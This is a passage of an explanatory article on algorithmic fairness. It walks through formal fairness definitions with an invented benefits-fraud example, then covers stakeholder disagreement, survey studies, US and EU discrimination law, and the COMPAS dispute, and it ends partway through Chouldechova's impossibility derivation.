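# Fairness as a goal for AI systems: why stakeholders disagree about it, and why a formal definition may not produce safe behaviour

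## What does it mean to give a system fairness as a goal?

Researchers in algorithmic fairness draw on computer science, law and philosophy to study whether automated systems treat people fairly and how to build ones that do. Most of the work concerns decisions people make using predictions, as when a bank predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan or a court predicts whether police will arrest a defendant again before trial. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes the use of such predictions in lending, hiring, online advertising, pretrial detention, child protection and welfare. Psychologists who study testing have worked on the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s, before these automated systems existed.

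To give a system fairness as a goal, someone has to operationalise it, which means turning it into something that people can compute, test or enforce. The result is usually a formal fairness definition, a mathematical condition that a system's scores or decisions must meet to count as fair. De Raaij (2026) reports in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, lecture notes for a Harvard course, that dozens of definitions have been proposed in the past decade, with no agreement on the right one. Several of them conflict, and the stakeholders (everyone who builds, runs, pays for, oversees or is affected by a system) disagree about which they want.

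### From a value to what happens to people

Imagine a town's benefits office that wants software to pick out claims for investigation, and wants the picking to be fair. Six things lie between that wish and the treatment a claimant gets, each made out of the one before it:

1. A value that people hold. The office should treat its claimants fairly.
2. A conception of that value. Honest claimants from every group should run the same risk of an investigation.
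3. A formula. The false positive rate, which here is the share of honest claimants whom the tool flags, should be equal across groups.
4. A constraint or an objective in training. The developers have the learning procedure predict as well as it can while it keeps the gap in that rate under, say, two percentage points.
5. A tool. The finished model gives each new claim a score.
6. The tool in use inside an institution. Caseworkers read the score, a manager decides how many claims they can look into, and payments may stop while they look.

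Part of what fairness means can be lost at each step between the idea and the system's behaviour. Whether it was worth giving the system this goal depends on how much is lost and at which steps.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow terms from the social sciences. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Researchers settle on a theoretical understanding of the construct, then operationalise it by measuring things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between the understanding and the measurement, and that engineers often miss the mismatch because they treat the two as the same. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who wants to find good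 employees and uses past salary to measure quality, so existing pay gaps between men and women, and between racial groups, become gaps in "quality". If the employer trains a model to predict salary, then salary is the target variable, which is the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict as a stand-in for what people care about.

Fairness is a construct too, so the benefits office has to measure both what it wants to predict and what it means by fair. Some of what people mean by fair cannot be expressed in a formula. Fairlearn's *How to talk and write about fairness in AI*, a style guide from an open-source software project, lists justice, due process and the remedying of historical injustice among the things that any quantitative definition leaves out. Nearly all the formulas compare groups or individuals. But a claimant who never learns why her money stopped has a complaint even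 if the office treats everyone in town the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* includes such non-comparative complaints, but notes that some scholars would not call them matters of fairness.

Researchers pay less attention to the later links. Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, observes that most studies look at the model, although problems arise at every step from the first idea to deployment. According to *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), people who call a predictive tool unfair often mean that it is liable to lead to unfair decisions. Two terms help to separate the tool from its consequences. A system-level outcome is what happens to people once the tool, its users, its institution and the affected people interact. Safe behaviour means that the whole system, in use, avoids the harms people adopted the fairness goal to prevent. A model can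 meet its formula inside a system that behaves unsafely. A system can also behave safely when its model fails the formula, if caseworkers catch the model's mistakes before anyone loses a payment.

The vague word "fairness" is still no safer than a formula, which at least gives people something to check. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, recounts that the city of Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

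### Counting right and wrong flags

The benefits office's tool uses what the office knows about a claim to produce a score, which estimates the probability that the claim contains an overpayment. The tool flags every claim that scores at or above a threshold chosen by the office. Y = 1 means that a claim actually contains an overpayment, and Y = 0 means that it does not. D = 1 means that the tool flags the claim, D = 0 means that it does not, and G is the claimant's group. "Positive" means D = 1 or Y = 1. A positive decision is good news for an applicant in lending or hiring but bad news for a claimant here, which causes confusion when people carry a definition from one setting to another.

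Suppose 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B make claims, with these (invented) results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayment, flag (true positive, TP) | 300 | 150 |
| Overpayment, no flag (false negative, FN) | 100 | 50 |
| No overpayment, flag (false positive, FP) | 200 | 100 |
| No overpayment, no flag (true negative, TN) | 400 | 700 |

The base rate, the share of a group that truly has the property the tool predicts, is 40% in group A and 20% in group B. A real office would not have the full table, because it would learn the truth only about the claims it investigated. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same problem in lending, where a bank never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

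Five rates follow from the counts:

| Rate | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 500/1,000 = 50% | 250/1,000 = 25% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 200/600 = 33.3% | 100/800 = 12.5% |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 100/400 = 25% | 50/200 = 25% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | 200/500 = 40% | 100/250 = 40% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 200/1,000 = 20% | 100/1,000 = 10% |

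Most of the group definitions ask for one or more of these rates to be equal.

Statistical parity, or demographic parity, requires equal selection rates: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B), where the bar means "given". The tool fails this test because it selects 50% of group A and 25% of group B. The four-fifths rule, a US guideline, is looser. It flags a selection process when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's, and it assumes that selection is a benefit. In the benefits office, people benefit from not being selected, which happens to 50% of group A and 75% of group B. The ratio of these rates is 0.67, so the tool fails this test too.

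Error-rate balance requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups, or P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for both y = 0 and y = 1. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this equalized odds. They also propose a weaker version, equal opportunity, which applies only to people with the "advantaged" outcome, such as borrowers who would repay. The benefits tool misses a quarter of the overpayments in each group, so its false negative rates match. But its false positive rates differ, because an honest claimant has a one in three chance of being flagged in group A and a one in eight chance in group B.

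Predictive parity requires flags to be correct equally often in each group: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B). This is the same as requiring equal false discovery rates. The tool meets this requirement because a caseworker who opens a flagged file has a 60% chance of finding an overpayment, whichever group the claimant belongs to.

The false positive share differs from the false positive rate because it divides by everyone in the group, including people whose claims do contain overpayments. If the office brought both groups' false positive rates to 20%, it would wrongly flag 120 people in group A and 160 in group B, and the shares would be 12% and 16%. Mitchell and colleagues list other fairness criteria, including equal accuracy and "treatment equality", which means an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives. The office's current results fail equal accuracy (70%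 against 85%) but meet treatment equality (one to two in both groups).

So the same tool, on the same 2,000 claims, is fair by some definitions and clearly unfair by others. The definitions use different rates, which matter to different people. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out that a qualified job applicant may care most about the chance that a qualified person gets the job. Mitchell and colleagues associate the people being judged with rates calculated among those who share the same true outcome. They associate the decision-maker, who knows only the prediction when deciding, with rates calculated among those who received the same decision.

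Unlike the other definitions, statistical parity ignores what is actually true of each person. De Raaij gives an example with two groups of four people, each with two qualified members. A classifier that gets everyone right in one group and everyone wrong in the other selects half of each group, so it satisfies parity. A perfect benefits tool would fail parity because it would flag 40% of group A and 20% of group B. Hardt and colleagues count both points against the definition. The best defence, which Mitchell and colleagues set out, is that Y itself may be wrong. If the office has always searched group A's files more thoroughly, it will have found more overpayments there, and that difference will carry over into every rate that relies on Y.

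### Scores that mean the same thing

The definitions so far apply to flags. Calibration within groups applies to the score S used to set those flags, and requires that P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s for every score s and every group g. Of the people in group A who score 30%, 30% should turn out to have an overpayment, and the same should hold in group B. Without calibration, a caseworker would have to interpret the same score differently depending on the claimant's group.

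Calibration is a weak requirement. Mitchell and colleagues note that a flexible model with enough representative data can meet it without any effort to make the model fair. It also doesn't require the tool to distinguish between people in the same group. Suppose the benefits tool gave every member of group A a score of 40% and every member of group B a score of 20%. These scores match the groups' base rates, so they are perfectly calibrated within each group. With a threshold of 30%, the office would investigate everybody in group A and nobody in group B. This would also satisfy single-threshold fairness, under which people with the same score get the same decision.

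### Treating similar people similarly

An honest claimant in group A might reasonably say that she does not care about averages. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, built a definition around individuals instead, now known as individual fairness: any two people who are similar with respect to the task should get similar treatment. Their classifier M assigns each person a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes. A function d gives the distance between any two people, small if they are alike in the ways that matter for the task, and D gives the distance between two sets of probabilities. The condition is

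D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

With one natural choice of D, if two claimants are 0.1 apart under d, their chances of being flagged may differ by at most ten percentage points. The office can always comply by giving everyone the same chance. The developers therefore look for the most useful classifier that meets the condition, and Dwork and colleagues show that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, will find it.

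This definition depends on the similarity metric d. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the availability of such a metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They imagine that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and that it would be public and open to revision. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) remarks, however, that defining the metric would seem to require solving a hard fairness problem first. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls the definition circular, since "treat like cases alike" has no content until someone decides what makes cases alike. Jacobs and Wallach object to the original paper's suggestion that society could agree on an approximation of the metric, because people dispute what makes two people similar.

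The condition is still useful, although critics who call the definition circular are right about where it gets its content. Once a metric exists, the condition rules out arbitrary distinctions between people whom the metric places close together, and it forces whoever chose the metric to defend it in public. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposes a practical way to learn an approximate metric by asking a fair-minded "human fairness arbiter" a limited number of questions about who resembles whom. This makes the metric easier to build, but somebody still has to choose the arbiter.

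### Why deleting the race column does not work

Removing race and sex from a model's inputs does not make it fair, because other variables, called proxies, carry much of the same information. This approach, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, is many people's first idea and is simpler than any of these formulas.

Suppose the benefits office in the earlier example deletes the group column. Suppose also that 80% of group A and 20% of group B live north of the river, and that within each group, overpayments are equally common in both districts. The north has 800 people from group A and 200 from group B, and 36% of their claims contain an overpayment, compared with 24% in the south. A model that sees only the district will learn these two rates, and with a threshold of 30% it will flag everyone in the north. It will therefore flag 80% of group A and 20% of group B without a group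 column, using a variable that predicts overpayments only because it stands in for group.

Stanford MSE 125's course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* makes the same point with a simulation that uses ZIP codes. In banking, the pattern has long been called redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of colour. Dwork and colleagues warn that richer data makes the problem worse, since months of online activity can encode a person's group in ways that neither the person nor the company recognises. They argue that removing the fields for sex and sexual interest from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that someone is gay.

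Ignoring group membership can also remove information needed for a fair decision. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a school that recruits for its maths team by looking at students' majors. If keen mathematicians in one group are steered into economics and those in the other into engineering, the school needs to know a student's group to interpret their major correctly.

Another response to proxies is to ask how the same person would have been treated in another group. Under individual counterfactual fairness, the decision about each person must equal the decision she would have received if her race, for example, and everything it affected had been different. Weaker versions forbid only some routes of influence. An employer might accept that race affects hiring through education but reject any direct effect. Someone has to decide which routes are acceptable, which makes the value judgement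 explicit. This approach also needs a causal model of how race affects a person's life, and scholars dispute whether "had she been white" describes a definite enough situation to reason about.

### Where a definition enters the machine

Once developers have a definition, they can apply it to the training data, the training process, or the finished model's outputs. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, surveyed 341 publications and found 123 that change the data, 212 that intervene in training and 56 that adjust a trained model, with 70 combining more than one approach. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, an online textbook chapter, notes that resampling the data can count as either changing the data or intervening in training.

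Changing the data means editing what the model learns from. In a technique called massaging, developers rank past cases, pick those close to the line between a yes and a no, and switch their labels. Constraining training leaves the records alone and changes the goal to minimising average prediction error subject to a limit, such as a gap of no more than two percentage points between the groups' false positive rates. Hort and colleagues caution that researchers often test these methods on public datasets, and that the results might not transfer to real applications.

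Adjusting the outputs suits an office that bought its model and cannot retrain it. Hardt and colleagues show how to find the adjustment that loses the least accuracy, using only the score, the group, and data on how past cases turned out. A crude version for the benefits office would keep a random three in eight of group A's flags and drop the rest. Wrong flags in group A would fall from 200 to 75 among 600 honest claimants, or 12.5%, the same rate as in group B. Correct flags would also fall, from 300 to about 112, so the office would miss some 72% of group A's overpayments, up from 25%. Setting a separate score threshold for each group would usually miss fewer overpayments, because a score carries more information than a flag. Both methods require the office to know each claimant's group, which it can no longer look up if it has deleted that column.

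## Why do people who all want fairness disagree about what it requires?

Nearly everyone accepts that fairness means treating like cases alike, but critics of individual fairness point out that someone still has to decide what makes cases alike. The principle goes back to Aristotle, who noticed the same problem. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he wrote that everyone wants a just distribution to follow merit of some kind, but that democrats base merit on free birth, oligarchs on wealth or family, and aristocrats on excellence.

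### One grant and three applicants

Suppose a charity has one grant of $6,000, the exact price of a nursing course, and three people apply for it. Ana has the best grades, which she earned at night school while working full time. Ben has the lowest income and no other way to pay. Carla has the second-best grades and the second-lowest income.

Ana should get the grant if fairness means giving people what they deserve, and Ben should get it if fairness means meeting the greatest need. Someone who thinks all three have equal claims will want to divide the money, but $2,000 each wouldn't cover anyone's course, so the charity would have to draw lots. Carla, who loses under the other two rules, could win the draw. The committee could agree on every fact about the applicants and still disagree about who should get the money.

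The philosopher John Broome offers a way to take all three claims seriously. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) summarises his theory as requiring that people's claims be satisfied in proportion to their strength, with a weighted lottery as the substitute when the good is indivisible. Suppose the committee puts the claims of Ben, Ana and Carla at 3, 2 and 1. Ben then gets a one in two chance, Ana one in three and Carla one in six. But the theory doesn't supply these numbers. Critics have argued that such weights are almost impossible to calculate, and committee members who disagree about need and merit will disagree about the weights for the same reasons.

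For Broome, a claim is something the committee owes to the applicant herself. Ana may be the most likely to finish the course, and choosing her may produce the most nurses, but that alone gives her no claim. His theory also separates fairness from benefit. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his view that people with equal claims who all get the same amount "have been treated with perfect fairness", however small the amount. If the three claims were equal and the charity kept its money, it would have been perfectly fair and helped nobody. Most people who ask for a fair system presumably also want it to help people.

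In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society's basic institutions if they did not know what position they would occupy, a condition he called the veil of ignorance. He argued that they would accept inequality only where it left the worst-off better off than strict equality would. These principles do not tell a charity whom to pick, though they bear on whether a country should leave the training of nurses to charities. Other egalitarians disagree about what equality is for. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) contrasts "luck egalitarians", who think people's outcomes should depend on their choices and not on their luck, with Elizabeth Anderson, who replies that the point of equality is to end oppression. A luck egalitarian would ask how Ben came to be poor, while someone who agrees with Anderson would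 ask whether the town treats people like Ben as inferiors.

Others judge fairness by the procedure. They would consider the committee fair if it announces its criteria, applies them consistently, hears the applicants and lets them appeal, even if it turns Ben down.

A developer who automates the charity's decision has to choose among these answers before applying any formula. A model that predicts who will finish the course suits a committee that cares about merit or results, while one that predicts hardship suits a committee that cares about need. Equal opportunity, the formula that gives qualified people in each group the same chance of selection, can't help with this choice because it doesn't define "qualified". The standard formulas also don't include a right of appeal.

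### One word in several disciplines

Some of the disagreement comes from people using the same word for different things. Mulligan and colleagues reviewed how their own fields and neighbouring ones, among them law, computer science, philosophy and the social sciences, use the word "fairness":

- Lawyers mostly mean protection from discrimination on grounds such as race or sex, and due process, which entitles people to see the evidence used against them and to answer it.
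- Philosophers connect fairness with what is morally right, and argue about whether that depends on character, duties, consequences or what people could agree to.
- Social scientists look at institutions and power. Many object to treating race as a column that an analyst can delete, because racism also affects how agencies collect the other columns.
- Computer scientists and mathematicians define fairness for a particular task, such as cutting a cake so that nobody prefers someone else's slice, or equalising error rates between groups.

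A lawyer and an engineer can therefore argue about whether a system is fair without contradicting each other. Mulligan and colleagues think this happened in the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, where the two sides assessed fairness differently. They propose a checklist for people to state, among other things, which theory they rely on, what they count as unfair and whom they want to protect. That should resolve arguments that rest on a misunderstanding, but a lawyer who wants defendants to have a hearing will still not accept equal error rates instead.

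### What people choose when researchers ask them

Surveys might seem to offer a way out, since developers could adopt whichever definition most people prefer. But the answers vary with the question.

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people without AI expertise to make choices that experts normally make. Each looked at a model that rates loan applicants' credit as good or bad, chose the characteristics on which it should not discriminate, picked a fairness formula for each one, and said how large a gap they would tolerate. They chose six characteristics on average. Fifteen wanted to check whether the model discriminated by whether an applicant had given a telephone number, a characteristic no discrimination law covers. Twenty people used different formulas for different characteristics. Across 128 pairings, participants chose counterfactual fairness (the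 same decision if, say, the person's age had been different) 31 times, a definition of their own 28 times, and statistical parity not at all.

An earlier experiment had the opposite result. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause found in 2019 that statistical parity came closest to people's idea of fairness in predictions of crime and skin cancer. Other researchers have found a preference for equal false positive rates in bail decisions, and for equalising both kinds of error in child protection. Luo and colleagues' participants had many options, detailed explanations and a researcher beside them, and 26 people are too few to represent the public. But no definition was preferred across all these studies, and a developer could probably find a survey to support nearly any of them.

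For *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues showed each of 777 people in the United States an automated system for prison sentencing, mortgages, health insurance or hiring. Some then chose among versions that ranged from strongly biased with correct results to unbiased with highly incorrect results. Most preferred the accurate end of that range: 80% for prison sentences, 78% for insurance, 75% for mortgages and 68% for hiring.

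Most people may mind bias despite their answers to the survey. It described the bias as favouring brunettes, who have no history of exclusion from mortgages, and people might have answered differently about race. Participants' written comments also show that they regarded unfair results as a failure of accuracy, so someone who picks the accurate system may believe she is choosing the fair one.

People's judgements of fairness also depend on what they think causes a gap in accuracy. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people, most with some technical background, about a model that detects cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was right 88% of the time and a model trained only on Race B was right 78% of the time. Participants then rated three final systems: one with 88% accuracy for both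 races, one with 83% for both, and one that kept the gap at 88% and 78%. Participants favoured equal accuracy when the separate models performed equally well or when they had no information about those models, but they tended to rate the system that kept the gap as the fairest when the separate models differed. This preference was clearest when the group with more training data had the lower accuracy, which suggests that participants thought a shortage of data could not explain the gap and attributed it to a real difference in how hard cancer was to detect in each group.

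The result is odd, because the system with 88% for both races is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the original figures as a reference point. If so, some of what looks like moral judgement may just be participants matching their answers to the numbers in the question. The sample was also highly selected, because only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey finished it and passed the quality checks.

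People divide along political and racial lines over systems that favour historically marginalised groups. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, ran two experiments with 1,193 people in the United States, one on hiring and one on bail. Participants read about an algorithm that either treated similar people the same whatever their group, favoured historically privileged groups, or favoured historically marginalised groups. People of all political leanings approved of equal treatment and condemned favouring the privileged, but they split over favouring the marginalised. In hiring, liberals rated that system about as highly as the equal one, and conservatives rated it about as badly as the one that favoured the privileged. In the bail experiment, the division followed race, with non-white participants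 more favourable than white ones.

Lima and colleagues also asked which groups participants thought of as marginalised. In both experiments, liberals were more likely than conservatives to name racial minorities. In the bail experiment, white participants were less likely than other participants to name them. So two people could both believe in helping the marginalised but disagree about a particular system because they have different groups in mind.

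People also disagree about fairness because their interests differ. Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, interviewed 40 people connected with a Danish recruitment agency whose software suggests candidates to recruiters. Most agreed that qualifications should come first and that age, gender and origin should not matter, but they had different concerns beyond that. Two sales managers, whose customers are companies, said that a small firm should be able to reach the same candidates as a large one. Three of the nine job seekers talked about getting feedback or a decent rejection. One sales manager wanted personality to count as a qualification and another employee wanted cultural fit to count, while some job seekers wanted recruiters to ignore personality. What counts as a qualification matters because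 a firm that includes "fit" can reject nearly anyone and still claim to hire on merit.

Many applicants seem to care more about procedure than about group statistics. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) had 1,919 US job seekers make eight choices, each between two hypothetical hiring systems with randomly varied features. The table shows each feature's average effect on the chance that a participant chose a system.

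| Change to the system | Effect on the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | +28.5 |
| A human decides after AI screening, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Rejected applicants can get a human review | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 |
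| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | +6.8 |

The bias audit, the feature closest to a formal fairness definition, mattered least. People valued the right to a review about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it rejected 30%. If they wanted reviews only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more as mistakes became more common. Wang and colleagues think this suggests that people partly value procedure for its own sake, although they note that participants may also have doubted whether appeals work in a system that errs so often. The choices were hypothetical and participants gave up nothing to get the safeguards, so the experiment can't show how long an applicant would wait for a human reviewer.

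### Different treatment and unequal effects

US discrimination law includes two conceptions of fairness that sometimes conflict. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group more than others, unless the practice meets a legitimate business need that the organisation could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where an employer's diploma and test requirements kept Black workers out of jobs without any proven link to job performance.

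An attempt to avoid disparate impact can itself be disparate treatment. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones, and it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. Firefighters who had done well sued instead. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment, unless the city had strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. A developer who sets a different score threshold for each group to narrow the gap between them runs a similar risk, since two people with the same score can then get different decisions because of their group.

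Judges disagree about the underlying value as much as survey participants do. Mulligan and colleagues point to *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), in which a majority of the Supreme Court allowed a law school to consider race to admit a diverse class, while Justice Thomas argued that the Constitution forbids classifying applicants by race. Twenty years later the Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions.

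The federal government has since moved against disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made enforcing it a low priority for federal agencies. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints of job discrimination, told its staff to close their pending disparate-impact cases by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive federal money. Disparate impact remains in the employment statute, where Congress wrote it in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still sue.

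*Mobley v. Workday* tests how far disparate-impact law applies when software screens job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023, saying that employers using its screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed, reasoning that a software company could be liable as an agent of the employers who use its tools. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and neither ruling decided whether they do. The choice of legal test matters for automated systems because a rejected applicant rarely has evidence of what a vendor intended, but a court can compare how often a tool rejects people in different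 groups.

Some states have gone the other way from the federal government. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that cover automated tools. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whatever they intended. A national employer may therefore face state officials enforcing a standard that federal officials have abandoned.

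European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, but draws the boundaries differently. Lima and colleagues explain that disparate treatment in US law requires an intention to discriminate, whereas direct discrimination in EU law depends on the grounds for a decision, so it could cover more algorithms. EU law may also be more permissive of systems that favour a disadvantaged group. Indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact. A neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means.

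The EU also puts more weight on procedure. Its data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, and rights to human intervention and to contest the result. Its AI Act requires human oversight of recruitment systems. New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit and to tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but does not require them to provide one. Judging by the answers Wang and colleagues collected, job seekers would rather have the right to contest.

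### Facts, interests and values

These disputes have different causes, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. Two questions help to sort the disputes by cause: would the people involved still disagree if they had the same information, and would they if none of them stood to gain or lose?

A dispute about fairness is about facts if better information would end it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2018 study in which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people reason in similar ways about whether it is fair to use a particular piece of information, but make different assumptions about it, especially about what it causes. Research can sometimes settle such questions, but telling people the answer may not be enough to end the dispute. Lima and colleagues had some participants read two paragraphs about past and continuing discrimination before judging the algorithms,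 and this made no measurable difference to their opinions.

When people disagree because they have different things to gain or lose, more research will not help much. Recruiters already know that writing proper rejections takes time, and job seekers want them anyway. The two sides can bargain, or one can compensate the other. It also helps if the party that benefits from a definition doesn't choose it alone. For example, an employer shouldn't be the only judge of whether "cultural fit" is a qualification. Rawls's veil of ignorance is a thought experiment with the same aim, in which people choose before they know which side they will be on.

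Disagreements about values would remain after both questions. Two committee members who have no connection to Ana or Ben, and who have identical files, can still differ over whether hard work or poverty gives the better claim. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1955), W. B. Gallie argued that some disputes of this kind are "not resolvable by argument of any kind" even though each side has perfectly respectable arguments and evidence. In his account, using an essentially contested concept inevitably involves disputes about its proper use.

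Mulligan and colleagues, among others, put fairness in this category. But some disputes about fairness can be resolved, such as when a lawyer and an engineer mean different things by the word, or when two people disagree about a fact they could check. For the disputes that do belong in the category, waiting for everyone to agree won't work. People need a way to make decisions that the losing side can accept, such as voting or discussion, and to reopen those decisions later.

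Real disputes usually have more than one source. An argument over an algorithm that favours a marginalised group may involve facts (is the group still at a disadvantage?), interests (who loses a job interview?) and values (does past exclusion justify present preference?). It makes sense to start with the facts, because people who vote on a factual question they could have checked may choose the wrong answer. But it is also a mistake to keep commissioning studies to find out whether need matters more than merit, because data can't settle a question of values.

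### How far agreement on clear cases goes

People agree about what fairness requires in many cases. Hardly anyone defends rejecting a qualified applicant because of her race. Lima and colleagues found that both conservatives and liberals opposed algorithms that favour the privileged, and nearly everyone Kaya and Bogers interviewed thought qualifications should come first. One might therefore object that the problem has been exaggerated, and that perhaps developers should build systems that avoid the clear wrongs and leave the disputed cases to philosophers.

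Much of the objection is right. People do not need a complete theory of fairness to prohibit something. An auditor who finds that a tool scores women's applications lower than identical ones from men can call it unfair without taking sides between Rawls and Broome. Mulligan and colleagues suggest reading the formulas similarly, as standards that it may be unreasonable to violate rather than full accounts of fairness.

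However, this agreement is more limited than it looks. In the experiments by Lima and colleagues, everyone liked the algorithm that treated people with similar qualifications, or similar charges and criminal records, in the same way. Participants didn't have to decide who counts as similar, which is the hard part, because the description had already settled it. A developer has to decide whether a gap in someone's work history makes her less qualified if she spent the time raising children, or whether an arrest in a heavily policed neighbourhood means the same as an arrest elsewhere.

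A human committee can put off hard cases or decide them one at a time, but software that scores every applicant needs a rule for all of them in advance. Most applicants near the threshold will be hard cases.

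## Can the rival definitions be satisfied at the same time?

A developer can sometimes satisfy two definitions of fairness at once. The tool in the invented benefits office example met predictive parity and had equal false negative rates, but it flagged honest claimants far more often in group A than in group B. No useful redesign could have closed that gap while keeping the other two measures equal, unless the tool stopped flagging honest claimants altogether. Researchers explained why in 2016, during a dispute over a tool that courts were using.

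### The argument over COMPAS

COMPAS is software that the company Northpointe sold to courts across the United States. A defendant answers a questionnaire, and the software scores their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Judges and parole boards can consider the score when they decide on bail, sentencing or release.

In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, its reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new arrests over the next two years. They counted any score above "low" (5 or more) as a flag. These were the results:

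| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flag | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, no flag | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flag | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, no flag | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flags that were right | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were almost twice as likely as Black defendants not to have been flagged.

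Northpointe replied that the score was racially neutral because its flags were right about equally often in both groups, a property called predictive parity. Other researchers found that the scores were also roughly calibrated. Both ProPublica's and Northpointe's calculations were correct. For Black defendants, ProPublica divided the number of wrong flags by the number of people who did not reoffend (805 of 1,795), while Northpointe divided the number of right flags by the number of people flagged (1,369 of 2,174).

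Northpointe also objected to counting medium scores as flags. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that the disparity grew when only high scores counted, and that Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as white ones to be flagged.

In that response, ProPublica also mistakenly concluded that flagged white defendants were more likely to reoffend than flagged Black defendants. Its own table shows that 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants. A flag multiplied the odds of reoffending by 2.23 for white defendants and by 1.61 for Black defendants, but white defendants started from lower odds. This difference in base rates explains why both sides could be right.

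### Counting the wrong flags

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the equation that connects the two sides' figures. Write p for a group's base rate, FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of its flags that are right. In a group of N people:

1. The number who will reoffend is pN. The tool flags all of them except the share it misses, so it makes pN × (1 − FNR) right flags.
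2. The number who will not reoffend is (1 − p)N, so it makes (1 − p)N × FPR wrong flags.
3. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every right one. If PPV is 0.6, for example, there are two wrong flags for every three right ones.
4. The number of wrong flags therefore also equals pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Setting the two expressions for wrong flags equal and dividing by (1 − p)N gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

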